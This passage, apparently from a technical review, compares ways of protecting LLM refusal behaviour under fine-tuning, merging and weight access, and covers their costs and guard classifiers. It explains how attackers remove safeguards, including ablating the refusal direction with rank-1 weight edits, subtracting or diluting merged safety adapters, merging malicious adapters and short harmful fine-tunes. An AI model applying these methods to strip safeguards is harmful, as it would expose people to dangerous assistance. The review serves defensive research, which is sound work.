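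Kim and colleagues tested their method, WSR-Tune, against jailbreaks. It rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates, computed from the model's activations on harmful prompts and refusals. In these coordinates, fewer numbers should carry most of the information about safety. The method freezes the 10% of numbers most important for safety and trains the rest. On Llama 2 7B Chat, WSR-Tune lowered the average attack success rate after full fine-tuning on mathematics from 20.8% to 6.9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%.

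The new coordinates seem to account for only part of this. Freezing the most important weights in the ordinary coordinates gave an attack success rate of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%. WSR-Tune also works with LoRA, but the main results are for full fine-tuning.

In Ham and colleagues' method, the provider attaches a frozen "buffer" adapter during the customer's training that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The model then learns little from any harmful examples in the customer's data, because it already answers them as the data demands. In supervised training, the gradient on the target token's score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives that token. For a token in a harmful answer, *p* might be 0.01 without the buffer and 0.99 with it, which would reduce the gradient from 0.99 to 0.01. The model still has plenty to learn from the customer's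 harmless examples. After training, the provider removes the buffer and merges in another adapter, trained in advance to restore refusals.

With this method, between 8.1% and 8.8% of Llama 3 8B's answers were harmful, whether none, some or all of the customer's training examples were harmful. Accuracy in mathematics was 75% to 77%, higher than after training without the defence. The buffer adapter alone reduced harmful answers to 18.0%, so both adapters contribute. The provider has to guard the buffer adapter, because anyone who can load it can use it to jailbreak the model.

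### Recovering selected layers

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, repair the model after the harmful training has finished. They first look for the layers that affect refusal most. The probe makes the weights of one layer slightly larger, then slightly smaller, and counts how many harmless questions with alarming words the model refuses each time. If *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ are the two counts and α is the size of the change, the layer's score is

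$$\kappa=\frac{c^{+}-c^{-}}{\alpha},$$

taking the higher value of two settings of α. A positive score means that strengthening the layer produces more refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the highest and lowest scores belong to neighboring layers, at +200 and −185. SLDR trains a LoRA adapter on just these two layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers. When the model runs, SLDR compares the activation of each new request with those of known harmful and harmless ones, and applies the adapter only if the request looks harmful.

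In tests with up to 20% harmful training data, SLDR cut the average share of harmful answers from 11.54% to 0.08% on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only slightly, from 92.39% to 92.32%. On Mistral 7B, which the harmful data had damaged much more, the share of harmful answers fell from 49.4% to 0.1%.

The choice of layers seems less important than the paper suggests. Training other layers left 0.9% of answers harmful on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.2% on Mistral, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% for the selected pair. Applying the adapter selectively matters more for usefulness. Applying it to every request lowered accuracy at classifying news stories from 84.3% to 72.7%.

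SLDR did little against jailbreaks. An attack that disguises requests by translating them into a less common language succeeded 66.8% of the time without SLDR and 61.5% with it. For jailbreaks posted online, the rate fell from 18.2% to 15.5%. SLDR has to detect a harmful request before it applies the adapter, and it may not detect a disguised one. Conditional steering failed similarly on encoded requests.

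The headline figures for these repairs are not a sound basis for ranking them. Two of the studies each trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples for the film-review task, a tenth of them harmful, and tested it on requests from the same collection. Without a defense, Ham and colleagues found that 79.4% of answers were harmful, while the SLDR study found 5.4%. The teams used different judges and training settings. SLDR therefore had far less damage to repair on this model.

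A provider may also receive a model that someone else has already tampered with. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods for removing and restoring safety in four models. DPO was best at restoring safety but made the models less useful, and a different method was best at removing it. Earlier rounds of tampering and repair had lasting effects.

### Protecting weights that anyone can train

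None of these repairs helps once an attacker has the weights, since the attacker can simply leave them out. Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the model for the attack instead. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning on a copy of the model and adjusts the original weights θ so that the copy remains safe. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

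where *a*(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack *a*, and the second term preserves ordinary abilities. Rishub Tamirisa and others introduced the best-known version, TAR, in 2024, and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and others retested TAR and a related defense called RepNoise, and found that modest changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat them. This is the same problem that static tests of jailbreak defenses have, because a defense can learn to resist the particular training runs that its developers simulated.

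Low-rank extrapolation, which Gabriel Perin and others proposed in 2025, needs no simulated attacks. It takes the weight changes from a model's safety training, keeps the few strongest directions and moves the weights further along them:

$$W_{\text{release}}=W_{\text{aligned}}+\alpha\,\operatorname{top}_k(\Delta W_{\text{safety}}).$$

The extra distance is meant to give later training more to undo, but an attacker can still keep training. Despite its name, the method is not a LoRA adapter, and it can start from a model that the developer has fully fine-tuned.

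Shin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGT*, begin with a soft prompt. They learn a single vector φ, the safety guidance trigger, that makes a frozen model refuse harmful requests. An attacker could simply leave such a vector out, so the team then trains the whole model to behave as if the vector were always there. For a harmful request *x*, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\lVert h_\ell(x)-h_\ell^{0}(\varphi,x)\big\rVert^2,$$

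where *L* is the number of layers, *h*_ℓ is the trained model's activation at layer ℓ without the vector and *h*_ℓ⁰ is the frozen model's activation with it. Other loss terms preserve the answers to harmless requests and keep their activations away from the refusal pattern. The released model contains no separate trigger to delete.

The table shows how often Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers to requests from the BeaverTails collection after increasing amounts of harmful fine-tuning. Vaccine and Booster are two earlier defenses that train a model to withstand harmful updates.

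| Defense | Before the attack | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.6% | 42.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Developer's chat version | 23.8% | 16.0% | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Vaccine | 0.4% | 26.2% | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| RepNoise | 0% | 25.2% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Booster | 0.2% | 1.6% | 13.2% | 43.0% |
| SGT | 0% | 0% | 8.4% | 37.8% |

SGT delayed the damage longer than the other defenses, but by 500 steps more than a third of the SGT-defended model's answers were unsafe. RepNoise and Vaccine no longer helped at all by then. SGT did better on a second collection of requests, with 30.2% unsafe answers after 500 steps compared with 51.6% for the undefended model. Since 500 steps is a short run, these defenses mean an attack needs somewhat more training, but they don't prevent it.

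### Do LoRA safeguards wear off sooner?

None of these studies compares LoRA and full fine-tuning versions of the same safeguard to measure how much further training each withstands. Shin and colleagues fully fine-tuned the models for every defense they compared, and Taraghi and colleagues varied only the later, harmless tuning. Mou and colleagues added refusal adapters one after another, but each new round of training was also meant to improve safety.

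A LoRA safeguard may be more fragile than one trained with full fine-tuning, but the difference may be small in practice, at least against an attacker who trains on harmful answers. An attacker can cancel a rank-1 update exactly with another rank-1 update, whereas full fine-tuning usually changes the weights in many more directions. But the attacker only has to make the model comply again, which does not require reversing every change. In these experiments, small LoRA updates undid much of the chat models' safety, even though the developers had trained those models far more extensively.

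A direct test would train both versions on the same safety data and match their attack success rates before the attack. It would then train both on harmless and on harmful examples, measuring safety at regular intervals. It would need several learning rates for this later training, since a single rate could favor one version, and it should include jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

A provider that controls the training can store a safety adapter separately, so that the customer's training cannot overwrite it, and add it back afterwards. Full fine-tuning lacks this advantage. The second adapter in the method of Ham and colleagues works this way, and the provider trains it once and reuses it for every customer. Merging it directly into the customized model reduced harmful answers from 18.0% to 4.7% but also lowered mathematics accuracy from 75.4% to 74.0%. When the parts that overlapped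 with the customer's adapter were removed first, accuracy rose to 77.5%, and 8.4% of answers were harmful.

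## Removing a safeguard without retraining

An attacker who has a model's weights may not need to fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Many safeguards are separate components that whoever runs the model can leave out, and researchers have found small changes to the weights that switch off refusals without training.

A chat user can only look for text that overcomes the safeguard, whatever kind it is. A company that builds on a provider's model may also be able to turn off an optional safeguard, such as DefensiveTokens. The table shows what the two more powerful kinds of attacker can do.

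| Safeguard | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Someone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Cannot remove it, but training may weaken its effect | Leaves it out |
| Separate adapter | Cannot remove it, but training may weaken its effect | Does not load it |
| Activation steering | Cannot remove it, but training may weaken its effect | Leaves out the steering code |
| Merged adapter | Can train over it | Subtracts it, or runs the original weights if they are public |
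| Full fine-tuning | Can train over it | Runs an earlier version if one is public |

Removing a separate safeguard returns the model exactly to its earlier state, including any refusals it had already learned. If someone deletes a soft prompt that a company added to Llama 3, Meta's safety training remains. A model that had no earlier safety training would have no protection.

### When the original weights are public

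Merging an adapter into a model hides it among the other weights but doesn't lock it in. If *W*₀ stands for the original weights and *W* for the released ones, the update is

$$\Delta W=W-W_0.$$

*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for both adapters and fully fine-tuned models. Anyone who has the original and the trained weights can undo either kind of training, most easily by running the original model.

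Subtraction is more useful when the release also contains something the attacker wants to keep. Suppose a developer merges a safety adapter and a programming adapter into the same model. An attacker who has the original weights can compute only the sum of the two updates, and also needs a copy of the safety adapter to remove it alone. If the developer trains both behaviors in a single update, there is no separate safeguard to subtract.

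Full fine-tuning gives no extra protection when a version of the model without safety training is public. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, note that this is true of Llama 2, whose base model anyone can download. But a base model is less convenient for an attacker, because it was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions.

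An attacker could also blend the weights of a model's base and chat versions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. As the share of base weights rose, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that a blend is always at least as safe as the base model, but these tests don't establish that, because neither measures whether a model carries out harmful instructions. A blend might do so more competently than the base model and more often than the chat model.

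### Merging and combining adapters

Developers often merge adapters for harmless reasons, such as giving one model several skills. If *N* adapters start from the same model, the merged weights are usually

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\Delta W_i,$$

where *s*ᵢ is the strength of each update. Averaging four adapters sets every *s*ᵢ to 1/4, which leaves the safety update with a quarter of the strength it had in training. Loading all four at full strength avoids this dilution, but the other adapters then change the activations that the safety adapter receives.

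In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) trained four adapters for Llama 3 8B, for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety, and merged them in several ways to measure their combined effect. LoRI, their variant of LoRA, freezes the matrix *A* at random values and trains only *B*. The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The main comparison used the last three merging methods only with ordinary LoRA.

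| Adapters in use | Ordinary LoRA | LoRI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adapter alone | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| All four, concatenated | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| All four, linear merging | 79.4% | 85.9% |
| All four, TIES | 77.8% | – |
| All four, magnitude pruning | 74.4% | – |
| All four, DARE | 74.1% | – |

Concatenation produces the weighted sum above. Linear merging adds up the *A* matrices and the *B* matrices separately before multiplying them. For two adapters of equal strength, the result is proportional to

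$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1.$$

The last two terms combine halves of different adapters that were not trained together. The other three methods discard some of the numbers in each adapter. They preserved programming ability much better than concatenation did but weakened safety more, so a developer who tested only programming would choose one of the less safe options.

LoRI's random matrices make the updates for different tasks nearly perpendicular, which should reduce interference. But when the team concatenated the adapters, LoRI preserved safety only slightly better than ordinary LoRA, losing 6.2 percentage points instead of 7.2. Dilution may matter more than interference. Ordinary LoRA also starts from random values of *A*, so its adapters may already be fairly separate.

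Efforts to protect a merged model's abilities can further dilute a safety adapter. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combined four adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3%. Halving the adapters' updates restored it to 70.5%. The experiment did not measure safety, but the same scaling would probably weaken a safety adapter. For example, Meta SecAlign let more prompt injections through when its developers lowered its scaling constant.

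Merging does not always make a model less safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairings of five task-specific Llama 2 models, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. None of the merged models complied with plain harmful requests from AdvBench, probably because all five models started from the same safety-trained weights, *W*₀, which merging leaves at full strength. A developer could try to get the same benefit by merging a safety adapter into the model before anyone trains other adapters on it.

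Attackers can also use merging to remove a safeguard. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that merging in a malicious adapter cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals of jailbreak prompts from 98–99% to 9–10%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks changed by about one point or less. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes merging methods that defenders can use to restore safety lost in fine-tuning.

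Jang and colleagues try to prevent unauthorized merging by training an update to work only at full strength. Their method, TRAP², minimizes

$$L(W_0+\Delta W)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\neq1}\big[w(s)\,L(W_0+s\,\Delta W)\big],$$

where *L* is the loss on the task, *s* is a random strength other than 1, *w*(*s*) weights the different strengths and λ sets the importance of the second term. The first term makes the update useful on its own, and the second makes it fail when someone rescales it. On eight image-classification tasks, protected adapters used alone averaged 88.1% accuracy with one of the image models tested, the same as ordinary ones.

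This would not protect a separate safety adapter, because an attacker can set its strength to 0 and lose nothing they want. It might help if one adapter contained both a valuable skill and its safeguard, since rescaling the adapter to weaken the safeguard would also damage the skill.

### Removing refusals from ordinary chat models

Even if a safeguard has no separate part to remove, someone with the weights may be able to disable it without retraining. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in its activations that controlled refusal. When they removed this direction, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For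 example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

Permanent rank-1 changes to the weight matrices had the same effect as removing the direction from the activations. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 159 HarmBench requests. The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model.

| Model | Plain requests | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG |
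|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not tested |

The results without the system prompt matter more here, because anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. On the Qwen models, removing the same direction for every request worked about as well as GCG, which has to search for new text each time. Llama 2's system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, still prevented most harmful answers after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. This suggests that the model could refuse in other ways, although they found that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference between the Qwen and Llama 2 models.

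The attack needed no training and no examples of harmful answers, and the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5. It also left most abilities intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, subjects on which chat models often give cautious answers.

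Wei and colleagues looked for the weights behind refusals in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They isolated the parts that mattered for safety but not for ordinary tasks, about 3% of the individual weights or 2.5% of the ranks. Removing these parts raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%. After one low-rank change to the 7B model, the ASR was 71% for plain harmful requests and 97% when the team added adversarial text prepared in advance. Average accuracy stayed at 58%. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some of these answers may have been harmless or useless.

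Parts of a model that support both safety and ordinary abilities are harder to remove. When the team removed the single rank most important for safety without separating the two functions, average accuracy fell from 58% to 38%.

Kim and colleagues found that freezing the weights that matter most for safety did not fully prevent damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the ASR to 94% with no weights frozen, and to 89% when the team froze about two-thirds of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety. Refusals may depend on a small part of the model, but fine-tuning can still weaken them by changing other weights.

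### Are low-rank safeguards easier to cancel?

Mou and colleagues describe a LoRA refusal adapter as a "safety patch". An attacker might find such a patch easier to cancel than the changes made by full fine-tuning, because the patch changes the model in fewer directions.

The refusal-direction results weaken this argument. The models in that study learned to refuse through their developers' ordinary safety training, either supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization, rather than through small add-on adapters. Canceling one direction still disabled many of their refusals, so low-rank training cannot be the only cause of the weakness. A more general cause may be that refusal training teaches the same response to very different requests, which a model can learn by using one shared signal for all of them. Full fine-tuning can also produce this simple solution, even though it allows more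 complicated ones.

Low rank could still make a safeguard easier to remove. Testing this would require training LoRA and full fine-tuning versions of a model on the same data and trying to cancel the refusal direction in both, which none of these studies does. The result might depend on what the adapter learns. An adapter that strengthens the model's existing refusal direction would probably stop working when an attacker cancels that direction, whereas one that creates a new direction might keep working until the attacker finds it.

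Ouro-1.4B runs text through the same layers up to four times, and whoever runs the model can choose fewer passes. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so can switch off refusals. Refusal training with LoRA kept harmful answers below 1% even with a single pass, but at that setting the trained models also refused between 59% and 93% of harmless requests, depending on the training objective. With three passes, they refused about 98% of harmful requests and 21–26% of harmless ones.

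### Spreading refusal over more directions

Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Canceling one direction left other parts of the refusal mechanism in place.

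*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two findings from 2025. One team found families of directions that control refusal. Another found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

Canceling a single direction can have a limited practical effect. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) measured this effect on small models while studying whether fewer refusals would help with legitimate security work. Canceling one direction raised compliance with harmful requests outside that work from 10% to 47%. The models' average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, so refusals had not been the main obstacle. Canceling four directions left unsafe compliance at 10%, so removing more directions does not always remove more safety. These compliance rates are imprecise because the test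 included only ten harmful requests per model.

Several defenses try to make refusals harder to remove by spreading them out. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes models to give longer, more detailed refusals. Abliteration, the common name for removing the refusal direction from a model's weights, lowered refusal rates in ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, in one case to 13.63%. Models trained to give the longer refusals still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after the same attack.

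Before the attack, the defense lowered general-knowledge scores by only 0.5 to 1.3%. The attack weakened the defended models' ordinary abilities more than those of undefended models, and the defended models no longer wrote fully coherent text. This damage could discourage attackers. But the results come from a standard version of the attack, and an attacker who knew about the longer refusals might look for several directions or use fine-tuning instead.

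In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits a model's weights to make the refusal direction harder to find. After abliteration, the defended Llama 3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the undefended model. The defended Gemma 2 9B scored 14.70 points higher, but it still produced harmful output at about the same rate as the undefended model, and the defense made it less useful.

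*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes another defense that developers can apply after training, while most earlier defenses require fine-tuning. *INSEP* (2026), a newer defense that tries to make the refusal direction inseparable, lists the attacks that each earlier method's developers used to evaluate it. These evaluations have the same weakness as static tests of jailbreak defenses.

### The safety gap in open-weight models

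Removing refusals is more dangerous if the model can then give accurate help. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiply two measurements to estimate this danger:

$$D=\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance}.$$

Accuracy is the model's score on harmless multiple-choice questions related to dangerous subjects, and compliance is how often it answers openly dangerous requests. The safety gap is the increase in *D* when someone removes the safeguards.

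One study tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It removed safeguards either by fine-tuning, including on just 51 harmful examples, or by canceling the refusal direction. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, although Llama 3.3 70B complied more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the safety training had suppressed answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

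The gap widened with model size because larger models answered more of the biology questions correctly, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. If removing the safeguard raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Safety tests on the original models would not show this difference, because *D* was below 0.05 for most of them regardless of size.

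Canceling the refusal direction also reduced the quality of answers to harmless questions less than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning typically lowered Llama models' quality scores by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Canceling the direction hardly changed the scores, although the team could not test it on the 405-billion-parameter model.

*D* is only a rough measure of danger. A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may still give poor practical advice, and the two tests use different questions. The results also cover only models with ordinary safeguards, not models trained to resist tampering.

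The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It stresses that a release is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a dangerous model down, which may stop casual users, but others may already have copies. If someone discovers a new way to remove a safeguard, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Stolen weights would give an attacker much the same power over a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

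Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain how well tamper-resistant methods work against real attackers. OpenAI used some of these methods for its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that even adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less of it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

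## Costs of training, running and updating

A provider that keeps its weights private can use any of these safeguards, so it can choose among them partly on cost. PEFT trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, which greatly reduces memory use but reduces computation much less. The number of trained parameters is also a poor predictor of what a safeguard costs to run or to replace after a new attack.

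### Memory for training an 8B model

Training needs memory for weights, gradients, optimizer state and activations. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every trained parameter. Developers often store these averages and a precise copy of each weight at four bytes apiece, while the weights used in the computation and their gradients take two bytes each. Before counting activations, full fine-tuning then needs 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for 8 billion parameters, compared with two bytes for each frozen weight.

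Activations take up memory because the backward pass reuses numbers from the forward pass to compute the gradients. In Llama 3 8B, roughly 84,000 numbers must be stored per token in each layer, or 11 GB in total for one text of 2,048 tokens. LoRA hardly reduces this, because the gradient of *A* depends on the input to the matrix that LoRA adapts. Training a soft prompt requires about 61,000 numbers per token in each layer, because gradients can be computed through a frozen matrix without storing its input.

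The table gives estimates in gigabytes for one such text. The LoRA adapter has rank 64 on every matrix in the layers, for a total of 168 million parameters, and the soft prompt has five vectors.

| Method | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state and working copy | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 16 | 96 | 11 | 139 |
| LoRA | 16.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 11 | 30 |
| Soft prompt | 16 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 8 | 24 |
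| Trained steering vector, middle layer | 16 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Difference of means | 16 | none | none | under 0.5 | about 16 |

The estimates leave out the final step that scores every possible next token, which adds at least a gigabyte of memory to each method that uses gradients.

LoRA's memory advantage shrinks as the developer processes more text at once. With eight texts of this length, activations take up 88 GB, and LoRA needs about half as much memory as full fine-tuning instead of a fifth. Developers can avoid most of this memory use by storing only each layer's input and recomputing the rest, which requires roughly one more forward pass. *Beyond LoRA* (2026), by the software company Hugging Face, describes a benchmark in which LoRA training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama peaked at 22.6 GB. The model's weights would take up only about 6.4 GB at two bytes each, so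 most of the rest was probably activations.

The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor measure of cost. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, propose a score that lowers a method's task performance *P* for each cost *Mᵢ*:

$$\text{PSCP}=P\prod_i\Big(1+\frac{M_i}{C_i}\Big)^{-\beta_i}.$$

Here *Cᵢ* is a reference value and *βᵢ* is the weight of cost *i*. The costs are the number of trained parameters, training memory, and computation when the model runs. LoRA ranked first when the number of trained parameters had less weight.

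### Why soft prompts save little computation

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by an AI company, counts the operations for a weight matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns. The forward pass takes *N*² multiplications per token. The backward pass takes another *N*² to send the gradient to earlier layers and *N*² more to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last step but adds 6*NR* multiplications for an adapter of rank *R*, so its share of the cost of full fine-tuning is

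$$\frac{2N^2+6NR}{3N^2}=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2R}{N}.$$

For *N* = 4,096 and rank 64, this is about 70%.

Training a soft prompt requires backpropagating the gradient through every frozen layer, because the prompt is at the input and the loss is at the output. Training therefore takes 2*N*² multiplications per matrix, or 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. A soft prompt of five vectors takes almost as much computation per token to train as 168 million LoRA weights. Training a steering vector in the middle layer takes about half the computation of full fine-tuning, because backpropagation can stop at that layer.

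A difference-of-means vector needs no backward pass, because the method has no loss to lower and so needs no gradients. The developer only has to run the contrasting prompts through the model once. Finding a good layer and strength can easily take more compute, since the model must generate new answers for every combination.

Measured savings can be smaller than the formula suggests. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. To reach the same level of performance, LoRA took 56% more training steps at rank 8 and 13% more at rank 64, so it still needed 95% and 85% as much computation as full fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run.

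The choice of training attacks affects the computation needed to train a robust safeguard much more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training multiplied the computation for refusal training by nine. Searching for injections and training took 288 GPU-hours for SecPO, compared with four for DefensiveToken.

### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

Using LoRA to cut training costs is worthwhile only if the model learns as much as it would with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two methods, using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps, provided that it adapted the feed-forward blocks. Adapters on the attention blocks alone did worse, even with as many parameters. LoRA also did worse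 than full fine-tuning when the dataset was too large for the adapter, and in some cases when each training step used many examples.

Refusal training probably falls within these limits. Mou and colleagues used about 4,000 safety examples. If the answers averaged 300 tokens, at roughly one bit per token, they contained about 1.2 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix has 2.6 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter. Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because the model may learn only about one bit from the reward for a whole answer. In the company's mathematics experiments, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also describes LoRA as surprisingly competitive for reinforcement learning.

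The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues used this ratio, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for both methods, which may have disadvantaged one of them. Unequal tuning is a common problem. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that supposedly better variants of LoRA performed about as well as the original once each had a suitable rate.

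Other studies are less favorable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a comparison with 10 to 20 runs per method, where LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures.

None of this research measured resistance to attack, which can differ even when ordinary performance is the same. For example, the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of StruQ did about equally well against TaskTracker's fixed injections, but GCG attacks succeeded more often on average against the LoRA version.

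### Running costs

The next table compares the costs of using each safeguard on Llama 3 8B, with two bytes for every stored number.

| Safeguard | Storage per version | Extra computation | Serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | none | no change |
| Merged LoRA | 16 GB | none | no change |
| Separate LoRA, rank 64 | 0.34 GB | about 2% | needs adapter support |
| Soft prompt, five vectors | 41 KB | five more input tokens | must accept vectors as input |
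| Fixed steering vector | 8 KB | negligible | must let code change activations |

Five vectors lengthen a 1,000-token request by 0.5%, and a hundred lengthen it by 10%. Because the vectors are the same for every user and come at the start of the request, a server can process them once and reuse the result. Later tokens still attend to them, which is one reason TV-DiSP's hundred vectors added about 9% to the computation per generated token.

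A separate adapter takes slightly more computation to run than a merged one, but it lets many versions of a model share one set of base weights. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B from a single A100 GPU. Twenty-five full copies would have needed about 350 GB for the weights alone. *S-LoRA* (2023) served 2,000 adapters at once. Its throughput fell slightly as the number of adapters rose to about 100, then leveled off.

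Loading adapters on demand can be slow. In an image-generation service studied in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), requests took 39.2 seconds on average with one adapter and 23.6 seconds without any. Most of the extra time went to loading the first adapter and merging it into the model. A safety adapter that applies to every request could stay in memory and avoid most of this delay.

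Software support also favors LoRA. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, lists LoRA as a working feature. But vLLM has deprecated soft prompts, according to *Feature Support*, a page in the documentation for vLLM Ascend, the version that runs on Huawei's chips. A developer could still add a soft prompt's vectors to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. Steering usually needs custom code, although a developer can add a fixed vector to a bias if the model has one in the right place.

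### Guard models and probes

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use separate models to check its conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such guard models from Anthropic, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the model's output. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

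Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made this approach much cheaper. They replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. They then added a smaller model to screen all traffic, so that the larger one had to check only suspicious conversations. The final version screens with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's activations *h* and estimates the probability of harm as

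$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

A probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model needs 8 billion. In a month of Claude traffic, the probe forwarded 5.5% of conversations.

Paid testers tried to find jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

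| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Requests refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
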